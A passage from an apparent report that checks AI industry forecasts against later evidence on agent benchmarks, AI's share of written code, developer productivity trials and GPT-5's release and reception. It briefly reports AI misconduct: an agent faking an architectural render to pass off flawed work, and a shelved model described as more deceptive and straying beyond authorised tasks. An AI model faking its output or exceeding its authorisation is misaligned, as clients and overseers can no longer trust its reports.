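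Scores then rose fast. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, against 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes both figures from comparisons that Anthropic published. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. That pace can't last long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

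The rise came partly from better models and partly from the extra help that testers gave the agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a budget of $30 per project for the original tests. By July 2026, Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours for each project, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. The testers had also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The simple formula leaves out this kind of error recovery, which the Center for AI Safety found improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

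The larger budget affects whether anyone would hire such an agent. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, since about five in six failed, compared with an average fee of $633 for a human freelancer. Actual spending was lower because the testers set the limit high enough that most projects would not reach it, but a client would also have had to pay someone to identify the acceptable work.

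Flaws in agents' work can be hard to detect. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that gave about the right overall success rate for the earlier models it was tuned on. For GPT-5.5, it gave a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that its crude 3D model could not have produced. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the proper software, and agents are still poor at operating such software. A company that used agents to check other agents' work could easily have thought their success rate was about three times as high as it was.

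In these tests, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, whereas they should have fallen if errors simply accumulated. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours. This does not refute the arithmetic of accumulating errors, because human hours are a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. But it suggests that, across varied office work, the kind of task matters more than its length.

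Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do everything a workforce does, because the benchmark excludes projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, which is a large part of most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job.

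### Muse and Dots

AI agents came into wide public use in 2026, mainly as personal assistants. Meta launched one called Muse in late summer. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Reaching that number took a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*.

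Many of these people used Muse to shop. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that high demand led Zuckerberg to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. A Dot can keep working on a standing assignment after the user closes the app. At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, could use them. Altman told Ortiz that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to learn how people used them (*Dots opens up*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, crediting efficiency improvements. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release as competition with Meta.

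OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists examples of what a Dot can do. It might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or see that a television has become cheaper since the user bought it and start a refund request once the user approves. These errands are very close to the ones Weil promised for 2025. American users can also let a Dot buy things, but they have to approve each purchase.

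Some of the features are more like those of a colleague. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses and that OpenAI is working on live help in meetings. OpenAI has also switched Dots on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, which makes them available to many employees but doesn't show how many have given them work.

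### Wrong, or about a year early?

Zuckerberg's figure of 10 million is the number of people who signed up for Muse, which doesn't show that agents joined the workforce. Some of those people may have tried Muse once and never returned. Those who kept using it to compare prices saved themselves time, but this didn't change any company's output. Better evidence would be the number of paid assignments that firms gave to agents and accepted without having a person redo them.

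Firms' announcements about jobs don't reliably show whether agents have joined the workforce either. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* includes a count from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That count covers all AI, not only agents, and relies on employers' own explanations. A company can cut staff because it expects agents to do the work later, or it can blame AI because falling sales would be a less flattering reason.

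It is fair to call Weil's prediction "about a year early." In 2025, OpenAI had a product for the errands he described, but it was too unreliable to make that the year ChatGPT began doing things for ordinary people. If Muse and Dots count as fulfilling the prediction, it took about 20 months to come true instead of the 12 he had allowed, a delay ratio of about 1.7.

Coding agents met the first half of Altman's forecast on time. He wrote of "the first" agents, so programming alone is enough for that half. Outside programming, the best agent available in November 2026 still failed on almost three in five freelance projects, too many for an employee to keep the job for long. There is also no good evidence that agents have materially changed what companies outside the software business produce. If the forecast is read to cover work beyond programming, it is still unmet after 23 months, with a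 delay ratio of at least 1.9, although agents are much closer to meeting it than they were at the end of 2025.

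## The prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. When its president, Mike Froman, asked whether AI would help people do more at work or leave them at home on a basic income, Amodei gave the example of programming, where he thought AI was making the most progress. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

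He immediately added that programmers would still specify what a program was for, make the main design decisions, make the new code work with other people's and judge whether the design was secure. As long as AI was bad at these tasks, he expected it to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those "little islands" of human work as well.

The deadline for the first forecast was 10 September 2025. In the second, Amodei said only "may", as Altman did in his forecast about agents, but some press reports dropped the word. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), for example, reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

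### Four ways to read the forecast

"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only the code at Anthropic. Amodei's words more naturally mean all code, but the prediction would be easier to fulfill at Anthropic alone, because its programmers had strong reasons to use its models early. "Writing 90 percent" could refer to lines of code or, more loosely, to the work of software engineers. Amodei's list of remaining human tasks rules out the looser meaning, but people understandably heard it that way because he was answering a question about jobs.

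The forecast missed its deadline on every reading, though not by the same distance:

| | Lines of code | Engineering work |
|---|---|---|
| **All code in the world** | Missed. Google was at about 50% in the autumn of 2025. Nobody has measured the worldwide share since. | Missed by a wide margin, and still unmet |
| **Anthropic's own code** | Missed. The share was about 50% in October 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. | Missed, and still unmet in mid-2026 |

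### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Amodei was therefore predicting a rise from a few percent to 90% in half a year.

In September 2025, as the deadline passed, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October, appearing with Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly."

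Both statements appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published later that month. It argued that the prediction had failed even at Anthropic. AI was writing about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but the company average was "more like 50%".

Redwood based its estimate on Amodei's public remarks, an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference that the figure was 90%, and private conversations with other employees, rather than measuring it directly. It counted code that went into a shared codebase and that people at the company might otherwise have written. It excluded single-use scripts and code that models produced during their own training. Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if those scripts were included. Amodei may have been nearly right on that wider count, but few people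 who heard him would have been thinking of single-use scripts.

Redwood Research objected less to the miss than to Amodei later saying that the forecast had come true and qualifying this only when asked. Reporters understandably repeated the unqualified claim. Redwood read "three to six months" as implying a median of about 4.5 months and roughly a 65% chance of success within six. A miss at 65% gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but not disgraceful for one forecast.

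The figures still varied in 2026. In January Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he had not written any code by hand for more than two months and that "pretty much 100%" of code across Anthropic came from AI. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%. The June report put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May. The Decoder's article on that report gave the figure as over 90% in the headline and over 80% in the text.

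Anthropic's other figures suggest that the true share in May was near the top of that range. The company said its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of them. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, engineers were writing 1.6 times as many lines themselves as in 2024 (0.2 × 8). That is hard to believe, since some of the company's engineers say they have stopped writing code. Claude's share would have been 87.5% if engineers wrote as many lines themselves as in 2024, and 90% if they wrote a fifth fewer.

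Amodei had allowed 184 days. If AI's share of merged code at Anthropic reached 90% at the start of May 2026, it took 417 days, almost eight months longer than he predicted, for a delay ratio of 2.3. If the share is still below 90%, the ratio is at least 3.5. The lower ratio seems more likely, given how fast the share was rising, but Anthropic has not published a number that would confirm it. Redwood's forecast of 9 to 15 months in all was much better than Amodei's.

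In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected over three years, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of one or two years is two to four times the length of his six-month forecast about code, though it would matter little in a ten-year forecast.

### Code outside Anthropic

At the September 2025 deadline, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared the forecast with what large companies had disclosed. Google had said that AI generated more than 25% of its code, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said "maybe 20%, 30%". Those figures were already five and ten months old. Google later said that AI had generated 50% of its new code by that autumn, so the gap was smaller than it had looked. But Google's 50% is still strong evidence that the rest of the world had not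 reached 90%, because Google is a leading AI developer.

AI's share of new code at Google reached 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Figures for other programmers are lower. A study in the journal Science, which Nolan describes, found in January 2026 that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that Americans put on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In October, Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reported a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, in which 90% of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47% of their code.

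Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked individuals what share of the code they contributed in 2025 had been generated or significantly assisted by AI. The average answer was 42%, and they expected 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027. New Relic, another software company, commissioned a survey of 200 American managers at larger firms that already used AI for software. Two-thirds of them said AI had generated or significantly reworked between 51% and 75% of the code. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging such numbers into an industry figure, because they cover different people and count different things.

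None of them gives AI's share of all lines, either. Suppose nine programmers write 100 lines each by hand, and a tenth uses an agent to produce 9,900. The programmers' AI shares average 10%, but AI has written 92% of the code. A few heavy users can therefore push AI's worldwide share far above what a survey of typical developers would show.

The technology blog Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder to Amodei than its author had planned. He had marked the prediction in his calendar a year earlier, expecting it to look laughable. On 13 March 2026 he wrote that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the world's new lines of code, because people were using it to build programs that nobody would otherwise have written. He gave no data, and nobody seems to have measured the share. If he is right, the forecast came true for code worldwide in at most twice the predicted time (a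 delay ratio of at most 2), but mainly because the total amount of code had grown so much.

Amodei's best-known critic at the time, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna, also forecast poorly. In the same week as Amodei's forecast, Krishna said the share would be more like 20% to 30%, as Fore reported, though he named no date. His range fitted what Google had disclosed by then, and Microsoft gave the same range a month later, but within about a year Google's share had reached 75%.

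### Why the share of code is a poor measure of work

AI can account for a high share of code by replacing what programmers used to write or by adding a lot of new code. If programmers write as much as before and AI writes nine times that amount, AI's share is 90%, even though it has replaced none of their work.

The added lines may also be less useful. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, looked at ten developers who did some programming tasks with AI and some without, and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa also describes colleagues at METR who had agents build things they would never have built by hand, such as a tool for drawing how the tasks in a project depended on one another. Such code is useful, but less so than the code people would have written first. Anthropic calls its own eightfold rise in lines "almost certainly an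 overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Even good code speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Let *b* be the fraction of working time that goes on writing code, and let AI make that part *s* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *b*) + *b* ÷ *s*)

Kwa considers one half a reasonable value of *b* for AI researchers. At that value, if AI makes writing code ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go only twice as fast, because the planning, meetings and checking would still take as long as before.

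The formula assumes that each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. But when code takes little effort to write, a researcher can run an experiment instead of arguing about it, so the gain can exceed the formula's limit. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times for Anthropic's researchers. Redwood guessed that AI writing 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive. Both figures are far below the tenfold gain one might expect if AI did 90% of the work.

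In October 2026, Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google was close to Amodei's forecast when measured by lines of code, but far from it when measured by how many changes AI made without human help.

### What companies got for the extra code

A better test is whether software companies finish more projects, since they do not sell lines of code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tests this with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026.

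The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton took the change at each firm after adoption and subtracted the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted yet. If output rose by 40% at adopters and 10% elsewhere, they would attribute about 30 percentage points to the tools. This works only if the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the tools, which might not be true if fast-growing firms buy new tools sooner. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends heavily on security checks, legal approval and trial runs, which take very different lengths of time for reasons that have little to do with growth.

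They looked separately at coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, and at agents:

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

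For agents, the results rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work. So at most two-fifths of the 30% rise in lines of code led to more completed work, and possibly none of it did. Firms may have begun to take on bigger tasks, so that the same number of tasks meant more work. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown.

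The extra code created a bottleneck in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Adoption had no clear effect on employment. For agents, the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff but are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers.

These averages probably understate the effect on enthusiastic users, because a firm counts as an adopter even if half its engineers ignore the tool. Research on individual developers finds larger effects. Mert Demirer of MIT, Leon Musolff of the University of Pennsylvania and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews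 did not rise to match.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether finished output has grown. One found that releases rose by 30%, while the other rules out a rise of even 15% in completed tasks. The gap may come partly from what each study counts and partly from the difference between a keen developer and an average firm. Both found that most of the gain in writing code is lost before delivery, in the work that people still do. These results could change, since Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before the strongest agents arrived, and agents can also learn to review code.

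### METR's trials with experienced developers

During the six months covered by Amodei's prediction, METR was testing whether AI made programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large projects, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

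The design avoids the problem with counting lines, because the developers chose each task before the coin toss and METR compared the time it took. Everyone expected AI to save time, including outside experts whom METR had offered up to $50 for an accurate forecast:

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
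| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A two-hour task took about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI, while the economists had expected about 1 hour 13 minutes. These overpredictions are easy to miss because they concerned tools that already existed. The developers' estimate afterwards is the most troubling, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had made them faster. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which programmers report their own gains.

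Becker and colleagues stress that the trial's setting was narrow. It included only 16 developers, and the margin of error ran from 2% to 39% slower. The developers knew their code extremely well, so an assistant could add little to what they knew, and the projects had high standards for contributions. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The result does not show that AI slowed down beginners or people starting a new program, and it certainly doesn't apply to the agents of late 2026.

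METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the time saved across the whole sample at 6%, with estimates of 5% to 25% for different kinds of tasks and developers.

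The true gain was probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. It concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound and began redesigning the study.

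METR returned to self-reports with a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR (2026) reported that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. This gap would be expected if people use AI for many quick tasks that matter less. METR doubted even the lower numbers. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and found both claims overstated.

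AI most likely made experienced programmers slower, or no faster, in the spring of 2025 and clearly faster by the spring of 2026. Its share of the code rose throughout that period.

### Mid-level engineers and whole projects

Two other executive forecasts were about the work engineers do rather than the amount of code AI writes. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that 2025 would be the year an AI agent had "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer". According to Fore, he added that dramatic change might not come until 2026.

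A mid-level engineer is roughly someone who can take a goal and work out how to reach it, while a junior needs step-by-step instructions. The agents of 2025 fell short of that standard. Judging by Anthropic's records of its staff's work with Claude Code, Claude succeeded at about 26% of the most open-ended tasks in November 2025 and 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Many of Anthropic's staff also thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If May 2026 counts as the arrival of mid-level AI engineers, Zuckerberg's forecast was five months early, a modest miss with a delay ratio of about 1.4. His remark about 2026 was correct.

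Amodei made a bolder forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Nolan reported him saying that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This forecast included the design and judgement that he had left to programmers in 2025, so AI writing a high share of the lines of code will not be enough to fulfil it.

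The forecast runs until late January 2027. To meet it on the stricter reading, AI would have to choose the approach and write, check and deliver the code for most projects, with people doing little more than asking for it. According to Anthropic's June report, large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and in October DeepMind's engineers were still steering or contributing to seven in eight changes. Six weeks leaves little time to close that gap, although Amodei could again point out that he said only "might".

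## Expectations for GPT-5 and other frontier models

Forecasts about a coming AI model usually predict both when the developer will release it and how much better it will be than the last one. Forecasters and the press were often wrong about the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5 by many months. They were closer about how much it would improve, although few people thought so on the day it came out.

### Two years of release dates

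OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Less than two weeks later, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) wrote on Twitter that he had been told GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* reported, based on his tweet, that OpenAI was expected to "roll out" GPT-5 that year. Chen had mentioned only training, and developers usually test a trained model for months before releasing it. He later said he had not meant that there was a consensus about AGI inside OpenAI.

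Sam Altman gave reasons to doubt the rumour. He said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and he told Congress in May that it had no plans to start within six months. Forecasters on the site INFER believed him, giving GPT-5 a 4% chance of coming out in 2023, according to Frick (2023), *INFER forecasters*. Their final forecast was 2%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*. The journalist Timothy Lee told Frick that GPT-5 might well take two to three years, which proved about right.

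Expectations then moved to 2024. Around the end of 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was September 2024, and traders on the play-money market Manifold gave a 62% chance of a release before 2025. A Metaculus question that also covered laws limiting language models had a later median of 22 January 2025, with the middle half of its probability running from June 2024 to 30 August 2025 (Metaculus, 2023).

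In March 2024, Business Insider reported that OpenAI was on track to release GPT-5 mid-year, probably in summer. One of its anonymous sources, a chief executive who had seen a demonstration, called the model "materially better". The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* repeated the story, including that OpenAI was still training the model. A Manifold market on the report, *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?*, resolved to "no" on 1 September.

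By then OpenAI had announced in May that it had only "recently begun training its next frontier model". Many traders had assumed that training started in 2023. On the day of the announcement, the odds of a 2024 release fell from 68% to 50%, according to another Manifold market, *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*. In early autumn, traders in *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave a 23% chance of a release before January 2025 and a 62% chance of one before March.

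OpenAI finally launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025:

| Forecast made | Predicted date | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2023, Metaculus | September 2024 (median) | About 2.2 |
| End of 2023, Metaculus question that mentioned legislation | 22 January 2025 (median) | 1.5 |
| March 2024, Business Insider | Summer 2024 | About 3 |
| About September 2024, Manifold | February 2025 (median) | About 2 |

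The later forecasts were no more accurate than the earlier ones, relative to the time they allowed for the release. The middle 50% range of the second forecast included the actual release date, but by only three weeks. The final median on Metaculus's main question, H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), was 14 August 2025, a week off, but forecasters could revise their answers until the launch. By that summer, traders in the Manifold market on release dates gave a 75% chance of a release before September.

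GPT-5 came out later than crowd forecasters had expected. It followed GPT-4 by 29 months, while GPT-4 had followed GPT-3 by more than 33, so OpenAI did speed up, but by much less than the forecasters had expected.

Later forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected GPT-6 too late. In November 2025 or after, a small group on Metaculus gave a median date of May 2027 for OpenAI's release of GPT-6, and a 25% chance of a release before 27 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026.

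Altman had little to do with setting the missed dates. Fortune noted in February 2025 that he had traditionally avoided giving clear release dates for GPT-5. In March 2024, the month of the Business Insider story, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first".

### GPT-4.5, the model that might have been GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably also an attempt to build a model called GPT-5. The traders who expected GPT-5 before March 2025 were therefore depending on OpenAI's choice of name as well as on technical progress. If OpenAI had called this model GPT-5, they would have been right with a day to spare.

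Until then, the version numbers had tracked the computing power, or compute, used in training, with each whole number representing roughly 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pretraining, the first stage of training. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold increase, so this was half a step and 4.5 was a sensible name.

Whether GPT-4.5's extra compute produced the expected improvement depends on the comparison. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months of one another. Meta's methods changed little over that period, so most of the difference between the models came from their size and training compute. tmychow extrapolated from them to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction.

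But OpenAI's rivals had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. He was speaking to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

The cheaper methods are part of post-training, in which developers train a pretrained model on chosen tasks and reward good results. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million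 on post-training.

OpenAI built GPT-5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Doing the same post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI does not publish these figures, so Epoch AI's are estimates. If they are right, OpenAI chose not to make the hundredfold increase in compute that some forecasters expected of GPT-5.

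### A "PhD-level expert"

At a briefing before the launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported that he described GPT-5 as the first model that felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic. According to Fortune, he also called it a "significant step" towards AGI. However, Albergotti (2025) noted in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models* that Altman quickly added that it was not AGI itself, which contradicted what remained of Chen's 2023 claim.

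Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, had earlier expected "PhD-level" ability for specific tasks in late 2025 or early 2026, according to a summary in the Manifold market *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* Altman claimed that level for every topic, a few months ahead of her date.

Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to an expert was fair for answering hard questions but badly wrong for doing an expert's job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives the comparison some support. On an internal test of knowledge work from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in about half the cases. Two equally good experts who never tied would each win half the time, so GPT-5 was close to expert level on those tasks, at least as OpenAI chose and graded them. But on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which take a professional many hours, GPT-5 produced acceptable work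 only 1.7% of the time.

Many people who tried GPT-5 were disappointed. The BBC's AI correspondent, who had early access, thought it "more like an evolution than revolution". In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI for the company, rejected the claim that GPT-5 talked like a PhD-level expert, although he praised it for business use. One of his colleagues was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 again the next morning. Wildeford's essay *GPT-5* described the consensus among good testers as "meh" and reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement for his own work.

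Some of the disappointment came from problems with the launch. GPT-5 combined several models and used a router to select which one answered. The router broke on the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, which angered people who liked them.

GPT-5's lead over its rivals was small too. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 74.9%, against 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, and it trailed competitors on some independent tests of abstract reasoning, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported. Even the 0.4-point lead is doubtful, because OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71.5%.

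### How large the step was

Altman had said that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to the rules of the Manifold market on the summer of 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one of the few measures that cover all three models. Epoch AI reports that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It went from about 9 seconds to about 5 minutes, and then to about two and a quarter hours.

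The second step was smaller, but it also took less time. Dividing the months between releases by the number of doublings gives the pace:

doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(growth)

This is 33.5 ÷ 5.2, or about 6.5 months, for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 28.8 ÷ 4.6, or about 6.2 months, for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The pace had not slowed, and Epoch AI found both steps consistent with the long-term trend.

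Ordinary benchmarks allow a less clear comparison, because most of those on which GPT-3 scored well enough to be worth measuring were nearly solved before GPT-5 appeared. Epoch AI therefore compared each step on the tests people were citing at the time. It found dramatic gains in both periods but warned that the choice of tests is subjective. Altman's forecast about the size of the step was roughly right, at least when measured by time horizon.

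### Why a numbered release can look small

People compare a new model with the last one they used. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year, so most users had nothing better to get used to. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

If the time horizon doubles every 6.2 months and every leading model is exactly on that trend, someone who moved straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would see a 25-fold improvement. Someone who had been using o3, which OpenAI released less than four months before GPT-5, would see about a 1.5-fold improvement. The reviewers who shaped GPT-5's reception in August 2025 had mostly tried o3 and its rivals, so they saw the smaller improvement.

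Before GPT-5, people on ChatGPT's free plan mostly used GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave them a reasoning model without making them choose one from a menu, which is why Wildeford's subtitle called the launch "a giant leap for normal people". Experts would probably have thought it a decent update if OpenAI had released the same system as o4 with a router.

### Behemoth and Grok 5

Meta had similar trouble with a very large model. In April 2025 it released two smaller Llama 4 models and announced a third, Behemoth, which was still in training and had nearly two trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Meta said Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April and then in June, but had postponed it to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.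 Meta does not appear to have released it since.

Meta never publicly promised a date for Behemoth, so April and June count as missed internal targets, and the model has no delay ratio. The announcement implied that such a large model would lead the field. Epoch AI found that Behemoth did not clearly outperform competitors' best models, though it used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

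In August 2025, around the time of GPT-5's launch, Elon Musk publicly said xAI's Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year. In November he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. He missed both dates. The delay ratio for the first is at least 1.6, counting only to the end of March 2026, but the delay is small in absolute terms because the deadline was less than five months away when he set it.

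### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

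A forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra in October was wrong, but that isn't evidence that capabilities were growing more slowly than expected. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer for an improvement. The company also said in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. Anyone forecasting a release date now has to estimate when the model will be good enough to sell, which was reportedly the problem with Behemoth, and whether it will pass the developer's safety tests, which was reportedly the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

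### Did GPT-5 show that progress had stalled?

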